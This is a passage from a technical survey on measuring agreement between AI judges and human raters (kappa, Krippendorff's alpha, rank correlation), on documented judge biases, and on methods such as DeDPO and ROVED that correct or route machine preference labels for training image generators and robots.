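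The researchers measure agreement among all three sources with a single number, Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters, even if some labels are missing. Alpha is 0.663 for the two people and falls to 0.410 when the utility is added. This drop comes from the same 23 pairs, so it is not separate evidence against the utility.

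### Comparing a video with a real recording

Unlike the usefulness of a tool call, every prediction in *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can be checked against a real event. The benchmark tests models that predict a video of what will happen from one image and a list of movements. A robot or a human hand has already carried out the same movements on camera, so the researchers can compare the prediction with the recording. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the predicted video shows a successful grasp.

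Four metrics make the comparison:

- **Physical state:** GPT-5.5 looks at the last real frame of each attempt and writes statements such as "The banana is on the table". It then marks each statement true or false for the predicted frame.
- **Spatial alignment:** An image-matching model finds the arm or hand and the objects in both videos and measures how far apart their positions are.
- **Local fidelity:** Three measures of image similarity compare only the regions that contain the arm or hand and the objects.
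- **Multi-view coherence:** The position test for the arm is repeated in three synchronised camera views.

The first metric contains a VLM judge, so WorldOracle is not a purely written oracle.

In the human study, 119 people compared 128 pairs of predictions. They saw the two predictions in random order alongside the real recording and chose the prediction that did better on a named dimension. The video each metric ranked higher matched 88.1% to 93.2% of people's choices, depending on the metric. With two answers in random order, that corresponds to kappas of about 0.76 to 0.86.

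Duan and colleagues also grouped the pairs by the gap between the two scores. They chart the agreement rates for each group and report that agreement stayed substantially above chance for all four metrics, even in the group with the smallest gaps. Larger gaps went with more one-sided votes, so the size of the gap helps predict how divided people will be. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.72 to 0.82.

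The study doesn't report how often two people agree, but its results set a minimum. If 90% of choices match a metric, two people who judge the same pair must agree at least 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time on average. They agree more often if the dissenting votes are concentrated on a few pairs. For the four metrics, the minimum runs from 79% to 87%. If actual agreement is close to the minimum, the metrics predict a person's choice better than another person does, but if people nearly always agree, the metrics do worse.

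The recording probably accounts for much of the high agreement, because it changes the question from "Which is better?" to "Which is closer to what happened?" On the drawer pair in the first section, a rater had to decide whether a firm grip mattered more than an open drawer. A rater who has just watched the real drawer stop halfway doesn't have to make that choice.

Judging one dimension at a time also helps, because the dimensions can conflict. In one prediction, the arm moved almost as it did in reality, scoring 80.8 out of 100 for alignment, but a drawer that should have closed stayed open, so the prediction scored 0 for physical state. In another, the robot correctly held a towel, scoring 100 for physical state, but the arm followed the wrong path and scored 9.7 for alignment. People asked to pick an overall winner between two such videos would probably agree less. The researchers did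 not test raters without the recording or without a named dimension, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Giving the VLM a recording doesn't make it reliable. In a check on 40 events, the researchers replaced the final frame of an attempt with the final frame of the previous one, which should have made the new statement false. The physical score fell by 67.9% on average, but a perfect judge should have given a score close to zero. Some statements may still have been true of the earlier frame. The judge may also have been lenient because its instructions reserve a 0 for clear contradictions.

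References can also supply a training reward. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a VLM to look at a scene, reason in words and give a short instruction to a fixed robot controller. A second VLM, guided by a rubric, rewards the instruction when it means the same as the one an expert gave at that point, so it can accept different wording that an exact text comparison would reject.

However, this reference is one expert's decision rather than a record of what happened. For the tabletop tasks, the "expert" was another VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded in 51% of attempts to arrange blocks in a line and 58% of attempts to make a V. A judge could recognise every match correctly and still produce bad preference labels, by rewarding a poor instruction that the expert chose or rejecting a better one that it didn't.

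### The right winner from unreliable labels

In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three AI agents make narrated teaching videos from written sources for 183 chapters in 41 courses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each video on its own for content, design, teaching, synchronisation and technical accuracy, plus one to three points specific to the chapter. The video with the higher score won the pair. Subject experts compared the videos directly, which gave 275 pairs with both kinds of label. A tie counts as half a win for each agent.

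| | Experts | VLM, 3-point scale | VLM, 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's win rate | 81.5% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Codex's win rate | 34.2% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemini CLI's win rate | 34.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
| Raw agreement with experts | | 46.5% | 52.0% |
| Kappa with experts | | 0.073 | 0.082 |

The experts and the VLM rank the same agent first by a wide margin, but their labels for individual pairs agree only slightly more often than expected by chance. The kappa of 0.082 has an interval of about −0.03 to 0.19 by the formula above, so the 275 pairs rule out moderate agreement but not chance-level agreement.

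Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Systems X and Y make one video each for each of 50 chapters, and an expert and a VLM each pick the better video for every chapter.

| | VLM picks X | VLM picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert picks X** | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| **Expert picks Y** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The expert prefers X in 80% of chapters, and the VLM prefers it in 70%. They agree on 31 chapters, or 62%, which is the rate expected by chance (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62), so kappa is 0. The VLM's labels reflect that X is better overall but contain no information about which chapters were better in Y.

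Errors on single chapters average out in a ranking if they don't favour one system, but some in LH-Bench did. The VLM put Gemini CLI about 15 points ahead of Codex, while the experts rated them equal. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the VLM gave too much weight to polished production and too little to accurate content. Agreement on which of three agents came first is also limited evidence, because two random rankings would have the same winner a third of the time.

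Labels like these may be good enough for choosing which agent to use, but they are a poor basis for training. A reward model trained on the VLM's labels in the example would learn to reward whatever distinguishes X's videos from Y's. It probably wouldn't help much in telling X's good videos from X's bad ones.

The low kappa may understate what a VLM could do. The VLM in this audit never saw the two videos together, and Wang and colleagues found that robots learned less well from VLM scores for single images than from direct comparisons. Gupta and Chandwani also don't report how well two experts agreed on the same video pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among the experts.

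A second test in LH-Bench shows why judges should not be validated against one another. Agents built web pages from design files, and three language models scored records of the agents' work on a scale of 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, averaged 0.60 between pairs of judges. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts one sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5. However, the judges' kappa with a human expert on individual runs was only 0.06. The expert looked at the finished pages while the judges looked at how the agents had made them, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it shows that three judges can agree with one another without predicting what a person will prefer.

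### Ties, and what "A" stands for

Gupta and Chandwani attribute part of the low kappa on the teaching videos to ties. The experts declared 36 ties in the 275 pairs, while the VLM declared 74 on the 3-point scale. The experts must therefore have picked a winner in at least 38 of the pairs the VLM called ties, which limits raw agreement to 86%. On the 5-point scale, the VLM declared 38 ties, close to the experts' 36.

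Yet kappa rose by only 0.009, so the difference in the number of ties can explain very little of the low value. Raw agreement rose from 0.465 to 0.520, but chance agreement rose by nearly the same amount, from 0.423 to 0.477, because a judge that declares more winners will match more of the experts' winners by luck. For Claude Code against Codex, raw agreement was 57.6% on both scales, but kappa fell from 0.121 to 0.044.

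Kappa also depends on what the labels "A" and "B" stand for. In LH-Bench, A is always a particular agent, and the experts chose Claude Code in most of its pairs. This raises chance agreement. If A were instead one of the two videos picked at random, chance agreement on the 5-point scale would be about 0.39, and kappa for the same judgements would be about 0.21.

Both versions are legitimate, but they measure different things. With labels by agent, a judge that always chooses Claude Code gets a kappa of 0 against the experts for any pair that includes it, whereas random labels give the same judge credit for often agreeing with them. A team that compares kappas from two papers should first check which version each used.

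Han and colleagues tested a simpler rule that counts only excess messages. It picked the same winner as people in 92.5% of the pairs it could decide, compared with 78.7% for the full utility. But it could not decide 22 of the 75 pairs, because their transcripts had the same number of excess messages. The researchers therefore also report tau-b, a form of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. Here it is the number of right choices minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all 75 pairs. The simple rule scores (49 − 4)/75 = 0.60 and the utility scores (59 − 16)/75 = 0.57, so the rule's lead almost disappears when the undecided pairs are included.

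### When one label is rare

Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that use software tools while talking to a user played by a language model. A separate language model, the user judge, checks whether the simulated user behaved coherently. It matched human labels 77% of the time but had a lower kappa, which the researchers attribute to failures being rare.

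These invented counts for 100 conversations produce the same raw agreement:

| | Judge says pass | Judge says fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People say pass** | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| **People say fail** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 79 | 21 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21 = 0.732, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.732)/(1 − 0.732) = 0.14. With balanced labels, the same 77% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.54. A judge that passed every conversation would match people's labels 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

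The low kappa is a useful warning about this judge. It found only four of the ten failures, and 17 of its 21 "fail" labels were false alarms, so it would be little help to a team that wanted to remove incoherent conversations. Kappa is also unstable here because it depends on so few failures. If the judge had caught five instead of four, with raw agreement still at 77%, kappa would be 0.19.

Labels are more balanced for the benchmark's other judge, which checks whether the agent completed its task. It agreed with the majority of three people on 86 of 100 conversations, with a kappa of 0.709. The other published figures imply that it wrongly passed 2 conversations and wrongly failed 12. Its passes are therefore reliable, but it failed more than a quarter of the 44 conversations that people accepted. The full table shows that the judge tends to be too strict, which kappa can't show because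 it is symmetric.

Preference labels become unbalanced in the same way if "A" always stands for one kind of item, such as the human driver's route in DriveCritic.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on how the team will use the labels and which answers it allowed.

| Situation | Main figure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, shuffled order, no ties | Raw agreement | Agreement between two people |
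| Ties or refusals allowed | Right minus wrong, divided by all pairs | Each source's share of ties and refusals |
| One label is rare | Share of rare cases found, and share of alarms that were right | Kappa |
| Scores on a scale | Weighted kappa | Each source's average score |
| Several raters or missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha | Kappa for each pair of sources |
| Choosing the best system | Agreement between rankings | Win rates and the number of systems |

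Right minus wrong works best where people chose a side. If people also declared ties, the team needs to report separately how often the source recognised them, because kappa with "tie" as a third answer combines recognising ties and choosing the right side in one number.

Kappa is most useful for comparing sources across several kinds of material that differ in how often ties or one label occur. Raw agreement can be higher on one kind only because nearly every answer is the same.

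Agreement between rankings is stronger evidence when there are more items to rank. For each of ten tasks in RideWay, an annotator sorted eight successful transcripts into four levels of efficiency. Eight transcripts form 28 pairs, while LH-Bench's three agents form only three. The tau-b between the utility and the annotator averaged 0.488 and was positive for every task. That still leaves many pairs in the wrong order, so the result supports using the utility to compare assistants more than it supports trusting each label.

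Whichever measure a team chooses, it should also publish the table of counts for each pair of sources. Readers can then calculate raw agreement, kappa and an approximate interval, and see which way the disagreements went.

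## Generated images: correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Developers of image generators mostly have to choose between people and VLMs, because no simulator records whether a generated picture is attractive. A VLM can label every pair cheaply, but people can label only a small sample. A team can measure how the VLM's labels differ from people's on that sample and use the difference to correct the machine labels as a group.

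### Six attributes and an overall rating

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) collected ratings from more than 40 AI researchers, who each compared about 30 pairs of images generated from the same text prompt. They rated each pair overall and on six attributes, using a five-point scale from "first image significantly better" to "second image significantly better", and could mark an attribute as not relevant. Several VLMs then rated the same pairs.

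| Attribute | GPT-4o, kappa | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kappa | GPT-4o, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested objects are present | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Anatomy and object shape | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Composition (position and number) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Artifacts, such as unrendered patches | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Style and colour | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
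| Overall | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The kappas are low partly because of the five-point scale. Ordinary kappa, which the researchers appear to have used, counts "slightly better" against "significantly better" as a full disagreement. Suppose a person uses all five answers equally often, and a judge always matches the person on which image is better or whether they tie, but never chooses "significantly better". The two give the same answer 60% of the time, chance agreement is 20%, and kappa is 0.50, although the correlation is 0.95. Weighted kappa would suit these ratings better.

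The scale doesn't explain everything, because people used it too. On a subset of the pairs, agreement between college students and the AI researchers ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the attribute. Only one researcher rated each pair in the main set, so agreement between people can't be calculated for the whole set.

Both VLMs agreed with people most about whether the requested objects were present. This was the only attribute that didn't correlate strongly with people's overall ratings, perhaps because both images usually contained the objects. People's overall ratings closely followed aesthetic quality. Claude's overall ratings depended much more than people's on whether the objects were present. A team that asks a VLM for one overall label may therefore get labels that give prompt-following more weight than people do.

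The results on anatomy conflict. In a separate test, the researchers showed VLMs single images of a 3D human body and asked whether the pose was possible. GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time, about chance, while a human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time. The VLMs tended to reject energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a football. When prompted to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their answers did not improve. On image pairs, however, GPT-4o's kappa for anatomy was its second highest among the six attributes. Comparing two images may be easier than judging one, but the question was also different, since "anatomy" on the pairs included deformed objects and missing parts.

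GPT-4o also did worse than the human evaluator on single-image tests of composition (75% against 99%) and style (62% against 79%). Small models trained for these tasks reached 91% on composition and 82% on style, but only 58% on anatomy. All the VLMs in the study date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines image pairs on which people disagreed with Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. Qwen tended to choose the image that followed the requested artistic style, while people tended to choose the more photorealistic one, even when the prompt asked for a painting or that image left out a requested detail. The paper illustrates this with four examples and gives no rate, but the pattern suggests that Qwen's errors are systematic.

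### Biases in judging text answers about images

Three other 2026 studies measured judge bias more precisely, but their judges scored or compared written answers and captions rather than choosing between two images.

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 judges on 1,804 samples, each with an image, a question and an answer. Each judge scored the answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers removed or replaced part of the input. They measured the drop as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 4/8, or 50%.

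| Change to the input | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Black image in place of the real one | 29% |
| Question removed | 32% |
| Both of these changes | 55% |
| Unrelated image | 52% |
| Unrelated question | 98% |

The judges nearly always noticed when an answer didn't fit the question, but they often gave high scores to answers about an image they couldn't see. With the black image, the score fell by 91% for Gemini 3 Pro and 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on, but only 19% for GPT-5.1. An option to answer "N/A" barely changed the results for the three judges given it. A prompt that required them to check the image, question and answer separately improved all three, though one only slightly.

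*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and all twelve scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without. A model may score its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers adjusted the average scores twice, first for how high each judge's scores were overall and then for how highly the judges as a group scored each model's captions. The adjusted score shows how much higher a judge rates a model's captions than the other judges do.

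All twelve models favoured their own captions in both settings. Without such a bias, about half would be expected to do so, and all twelve would do so by chance roughly once in 4,000 tries. Some models also favoured captions from related models. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 ratings of one another's captions were above zero. Combining five judges nearly eliminated the preference for their own captions. The combined judges matched human scores about as well as GPT-4o did on one dataset and slightly less well on another.

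In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct answer and a copy with a visual detail changed, such as a colour or a count. Qwen2.5-VL failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. The researchers also asked it about the detail directly. It both failed to prefer the correct answer and got the detail wrong in 14.0% of cases, so it had misread the image. In the other 16.4%, it got the detail right but still failed to prefer the correct answer. A second judge, trained for evaluation, failed in 23.5% of cases, and in more than half of those it answered the direct question correctly. Some of those direct answers may have been lucky guesses. Training on such altered answers reduced the second judge's error rate to 14.3%.

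These rates don't carry over to image pairs, where there is no persuasive text to affect the judge's choice. The self-preference result may still be relevant, since the Gemini judge that Ogata and colleagues tested also favoured Gemini's video edits. A team could adapt the black-image test by having a VLM compare the same two images under an unrelated prompt. If its choice rarely changes, the prompt probably has little effect on its judgments.

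### Correcting an average

Suppose a VLM labels 10,000 image pairs and prefers the more saturated image in 60% of them. People label a random 400 of these pairs. On those 400, the VLM prefers the more saturated image in 61% and people do so in 53%, so the VLM overstates the preference by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs is

$$60\% + (53\% - 61\%) = 52\%$$

This doesn't require knowing which of the other 9,600 labels are wrong.

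The human figure of 53% is an unbiased estimate, so the VLM is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. It can do so because some of the sampling error in the human figure also affects the VLM's figure for the same sample. The VLM chose saturated images slightly more often in the sample than in the whole set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many pairs in which the saturated image is better. The correction therefore lowers the human figure by one percentage point.

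How much precision this adds depends on how often the VLM and people disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of the sample of *n* pairs, and the VLM's bias is *b* (here 0.08), the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - b^2}{n}}$$

This leaves out the much smaller sampling error in the 60%. The human labels alone have a standard error of 2.5 points.

| VLM agrees with people on | Standard error after correction | Human labels needed for the same precision without a VLM |
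|---|---|---|
| 90% of pairs | 1.5 points | about 1,060 |
| 80% of pairs | 2.2 points | about 520 |
| 50% of pairs | 3.5 points | about 200 |

If the VLM agrees with human raters only at chance level, the corrected estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The VLM improves the estimate only when agreement is above about 75%, or a kappa of about 0.5.

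A team can avoid this loss by giving the machine labels less weight. Multiplying both VLM figures by the same weight keeps the estimate unbiased. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 53% + 0.5 × (60% − 61%) = 52.5%. When the labels are fairly balanced and the machine-labelled set is much larger than the sample, the best weight is close to kappa, which is about 0.6 for a VLM that agrees with people on 80% of pairs.

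### The same correction in a training loss

DeDPO, short for debiased DPO, applies this idea to the training penalty in place of a percentage. Let *N* be the number of all pairs and *n* the number that people have labelled. For each pair, ℓ is the usual DPO penalty for the label in brackets. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\text{machine}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell(\text{human}) - \ell(\text{machine})\big]$$

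The first term is the average penalty with machine labels on every pair, including those that people also labelled. The second is the average difference that human labels make on the subset. If the subset is random, the machine terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that the model would have if people had labelled everything. (An image generator can't easily compute the probability of a whole image, so the method estimates it from how well the model removes added noise from each image, compared with the frozen copy.)

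Pham and colleagues show that this is the same as training on all the pairs with one adjusted label each. Let a label of 1 mean that the first image is better and 0 that the second is. A pair without a human label keeps its machine label *m*. A pair with a human label *z* gets

$$m + \frac{N}{n}(z - m)$$

If the two labels agree, the VLM's label stays the same. If the VLM's label is 1, the person's label is 0, and people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the adjusted label is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3.

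A label of −3 offsets the machine's errors on similar pairs that no person has labelled. Suppose four similar pairs all have the wrong machine label, 1, and a person has labelled one of them 0. The model starts by predicting 50% for each pair, and each label pushes it by the difference between that probability and the label. The three pairs without a human label push it the wrong way by 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. The corrected pair, now labelled −3, pushes it the right way by 0.5 − (−3) = 3.5. The net push is 2.0 in the right direction, the same as four correct labels would give.

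That strength is also a risk, because DeDPO treats human labels as the truth and doesn't correct human mistakes. With 1,200 human labels in a set of 100,000 pairs, the multiplier is 83, so a careless human answer that contradicts a correct machine label can do a lot of damage.

### Conditions for an unbiased correction

The most important condition is that people label a random sample, or that the team reweights the sample to match the whole set. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs are easy and 2,000 are hard, and the VLM overstates the preference for saturation by 5 points on easy pairs and 20 on hard ones. The overall bias is 8 points, so the estimate should fall from 60% to 52%. If people label only hard pairs, the correction will be 20 points and the estimate will fall to 40%. A system that sends people only its most uncertain pairs creates this kind of sample.

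Reweighting works as long as every kind of pair has some chance of a human label, but no weight can make up for a kind that people never label. If people label 400 of 8,000 easy pairs and 400 of 2,000 hard ones, each labelled easy pair stands for 20 pairs and each labelled hard pair for 5. If the correction is 5 points for easy pairs and 20 for hard ones, the weighted correction is (8,000 × 5 + 2,000 × 20)/10,000 = 8 points. Without the weights it would be 12.5. Pham and colleagues drew their subset uniformly and found little gain from weights that varied between pairs.

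The machine labels must also come from a judge that wasn't trained on the human subset used for the correction. A judge trained on those labels will tend to reproduce them, so the differences between human and machine labels shrink towards zero and the correction disappears, even if the judge is wrong outside the subset. This happens in self-training, where the image generator's own earlier predictions serve as labels. Using half the human subset to train the judge and half for the correction would solve the problem in theory, but Pham and colleagues say it makes both noticeably worse when human labels are scarce.

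The judge must also label the human-rated subset and the remaining pairs in the same way. If the team changes the VLM or its prompt after the judge has labelled the subset, the measured difference between human and machine labels may no longer apply to the remaining pairs.

### DeDPO against plain DPO

Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL. In the main tests, they used 5,000 pairs from either the FiFA or the HPDv2 dataset and kept the human labels for only 1,250. The other 3,750 received labels from self-training, CLIP (an older model that scores how well an image matches a text) or Qwen2.5-VL. Plain DPO treated human and machine labels alike.

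The table gives the average PickScore of the generated images. PickScore is a model trained to predict human preferences. For the machine sources, the first number is for plain DPO and the second is for DeDPO.

| Data and generator | 1,250 human labels only | Self-training | CLIP | Qwen | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.79 → 21.84 | 21.46 → 21.90 | 21.71 → 21.91 | 21.88 |
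| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.60 → 22.62 | 22.50 → 22.57 | 22.61 → 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.60 → 21.65 | 21.53 → 21.60 | 21.69 → 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.50 → 22.52 | 22.45 → 22.44 | 22.52 → 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, and plain DPO was slightly ahead in the other two. The largest gains came on FiFA, where DeDPO with Qwen's labels roughly matched training on four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, even the extra human labels brought almost no improvement, so a better method could add little.

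Qwen's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs in a held-out subset and CLIP's on about 50%, which correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0. CLIP's labels should therefore add nothing once corrected. As expected, in three of the four rows, training with them scored within 0.04 of training on the 1,250 human labels alone, but for SD1.5 on FiFA it scored 0.14 higher. The paper doesn't explain how labels at chance level could help, so this result needs repeating.

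The correction improved self-training by only 0.02 to 0.05, perhaps because the correction shrinks when the judge has already learned the human labels. The ranking of the sources also depends on the measure. On HPSv2, another model of human preferences, self-training with DeDPO scored highest of the three for SD1.5 on FiFA, at 27.92 against 27.80 for Qwen.

Adding more of Qwen's labels helped surprisingly little. These results are for SD1.5 with about 1,200 human labels throughout:

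| Machine labels | Plain DPO | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

With plain DPO, human labels make up a shrinking share of the data as machine labels are added, and at three of the four sizes the result was worse than with no machine labels (21.76). DeDPO stayed ahead, but 26 times as many machine labels didn't improve it. This matches the averaging example, in which more machine labels reduce the error in the first term but the error in the correction still depends on the number of human labels. A team that already has several machine labels for every human one should probably spend any further money on human labels.

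Pham and colleagues also replaced Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of which they had reversed at random. The error rate was about the same as Qwen's, but both plain DPO (21.49 against 21.71 with Qwen's labels) and DeDPO (21.72 against 21.91) did worse. Qwen's errors probably fell more often on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm, while the random reversals were as likely to hit obvious pairs as close ones.

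The differences in all these tests are small. PickScore varied by only about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, but those runs appear to have regenerated the images without retraining the models, so the variation from training is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, compared the finished images for 200 prompts. It preferred DeDPO's SDXL images to those from plain DPO on the same labels in 76–78% of comparisons of general preference and visual appeal. That is a much clearer win than the PickScore differences, but Gemini may favor the same kinds of images as the VLM whose labels trained the generator.

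### When correction can replace routing

A team can use correction instead of routing when it needs an average or a trained model, can afford a random human sample, and has a VLM judge that agrees with people on well over 75% of pairs. The team then doesn't need to predict which pairs the VLM will get wrong. A random sample is easy to set up, and the team can also use it to measure the VLM's kappa with people.

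Correction can't replace routing when each individual label matters, for example in a test set or a choice between two particular images. In the saturation example, correction changes the average from 60% to 52% but leaves all the wrong labels in place, so someone still has to find them. Correction also isn't much use when the VLM is near chance, as the 2024 models were on single images of human poses. People should label those pairs, or a written oracle should if the deciding fact is measurable.

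Random sampling works less well for rare kinds of pairs. If the preference depends on anatomy in 2% of 5,000 pairs, a random quarter of the set will include only about 25 of them, too few to correct a bias specific to anatomy. The loss stays unbiased, but the model may learn little about hands and limbs from so few human labels. If the prompts make these pairs easy to find, the team can have people label all 100, each with a weight of 1, and a random sample of the rest, weighted up as before.

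## ROVED: sending only the doubtful pairs to a costlier source

DeDPO corrects for a cheap source's errors on average, without identifying which labels are wrong. ROVED, a method for training robots, checks each pair for a doubtful label and requests a better, costlier one for only some of the doubtful pairs. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, where it reduced the number of costly labels needed by 50–80%. Its check for doubtful labels works better on random errors than on consistent ones.

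### A cheap label and a check

The cheap source is a vision-language embedding model, which turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers. It writes no answers, unlike a VLM judge. The lists for an image and a sentence point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image, and ROVED uses that similarity to score each frame:

$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\|F_L(l)\|\;\|F_I(o_t)\|}$$

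Here *F*_L(*l*) is the list for the task description and *F*_I(*o*_t) is the list for frame *t*. ROVED adds up the scores over each 50-frame clip and prefers the clip with the larger sum. A label takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about five seconds for a Gemini 1.5 Pro query. But the scores only roughly follow the robot's progress.

The reward model then checks the label. If it gives the label a probability of *p*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between label and prediction is

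$$D_{KL}(\tilde y \,\|\, P) = \sum_i \tilde y_i \ln \frac{\tilde y_i}{P_i} = -\ln p$$

The sum reduces to −ln *p* because the label puts all its weight on one clip. This is the same penalty that the reward model pays in training. Two thresholds then decide what happens to the label. With illustrative thresholds of 0.9 and 2.3:

| Probability the reward model gives the label | Divergence | Result |
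|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | Keep the label |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | Send the pair to the costlier source, if the budget allows |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | Flip the label |

In practice the lower threshold moves during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

The first two terms come from *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for learning from unreliable labels. If the reward model's penalty on a correct label is never more than ρ, the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ) and the wrong one at most 1 − e^(−ρ). A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), or about −ln ρ + ρ/2. If ρ is 0.5, any label with a divergence below about 0.93 must be correct.

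The proof assumes that ρ is known, which would require knowing which labels are correct. The method instead uses the largest penalty among the labels it kept at the last update, so any wrong labels it kept affect the next threshold.

The third term raises the threshold because the robot's behaviour keeps changing, and a correct label on unfamiliar behaviour can look wrong. In this term, *s* is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β_t falls from 3 to 1 during training. With α = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5 (the last two values are invented), the threshold falls from 2.44 to 1.44. At 1.44, ROVED keeps any label that the reward model gives at least a 24% chance.

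The upper threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, so ROVED flips a label only when the reward model assigns it a probability below one in a thousand. At that threshold, the third label in the table would go to the middle band instead. Flipping can still improve performance. When Cheng and colleagues reversed 30% of a written oracle's labels at random, their full method succeeded in 80% of attempts at a button-pressing task. Success fell to 51% without flipping and to 35% without the lower threshold, though results varied widely between the five runs.

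### Which pairs get a costly label

In ROVED, the "uncertain" pairs in the middle band are those on which the reward model contradicts the cheaper source. Many close calls never reach that band. If the reward model scores both options in a pair equally, it gives the cheaper source's label a probability of 0.5, and the divergence is 0.69. That is below the lower threshold in the example, so ROVED keeps the label. SPEAR also chooses its queries selectively, but by avoiding pairs that its VLM probably can't answer.

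Keeping labels on close calls may do little harm. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used a small Qwen2.5-VL model to label images of a pole balanced on a cart. The model got 46% of the pairs wrong, yet training on its labels gave a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random (closer to zero is better). The researchers explain that most of the model's errors were on similar images. On a robot soccer task, which requires judging depth, the model also got 46% wrong, and the robot failed whether the errors were the model's or random.

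ROVED first uses 250 labels from the costlier source to train the reward model and adapt the embedding model. Then, every 3,000 steps, it labels 128 new pairs with the cheaper source and sends up to 32 pairs from the middle band to the costlier one. It leaves the other pairs in that band out of the reward model's training unless a later check moves them out of the band.

With a budget of 1,000 costly labels, the 750 left after the start could run out in 24 rounds, or about 72,000 steps, leaving none for the robot's later behaviour.

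ROVED also uses the labels from the costlier source to improve the embedding model's labels. It leaves the embedding model unchanged but trains two small networks on top of it, using the costlier source's labels and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the adapted model predicts from two successive frames which action the robot took between them.

### Savings on eight robot tasks

Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, which uses only costly labels. The project page, also titled *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), gives the budgets at which the two performed about equally on four Meta-World tasks:

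| Task | Costly labels, ROVED | Costly labels, PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Press a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

(The paper gives 63.5% for the button.) The saving was 67% on Sweep Into and about half on the other three tasks (door opening, drawer closing and window opening). SURF and MRN, two other methods designed to use fewer labels, did worse than ROVED on the same budgets. Using the embedding model's scores directly as a reward, with no costly labels, produced no meaningful success on any task.

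The paper shows success rates only in charts. To set the budgets, the researchers first looked for the smallest number of labels that let PEBBLE succeed more than half the time. A robot that matches PEBBLE may therefore still fail fairly often.

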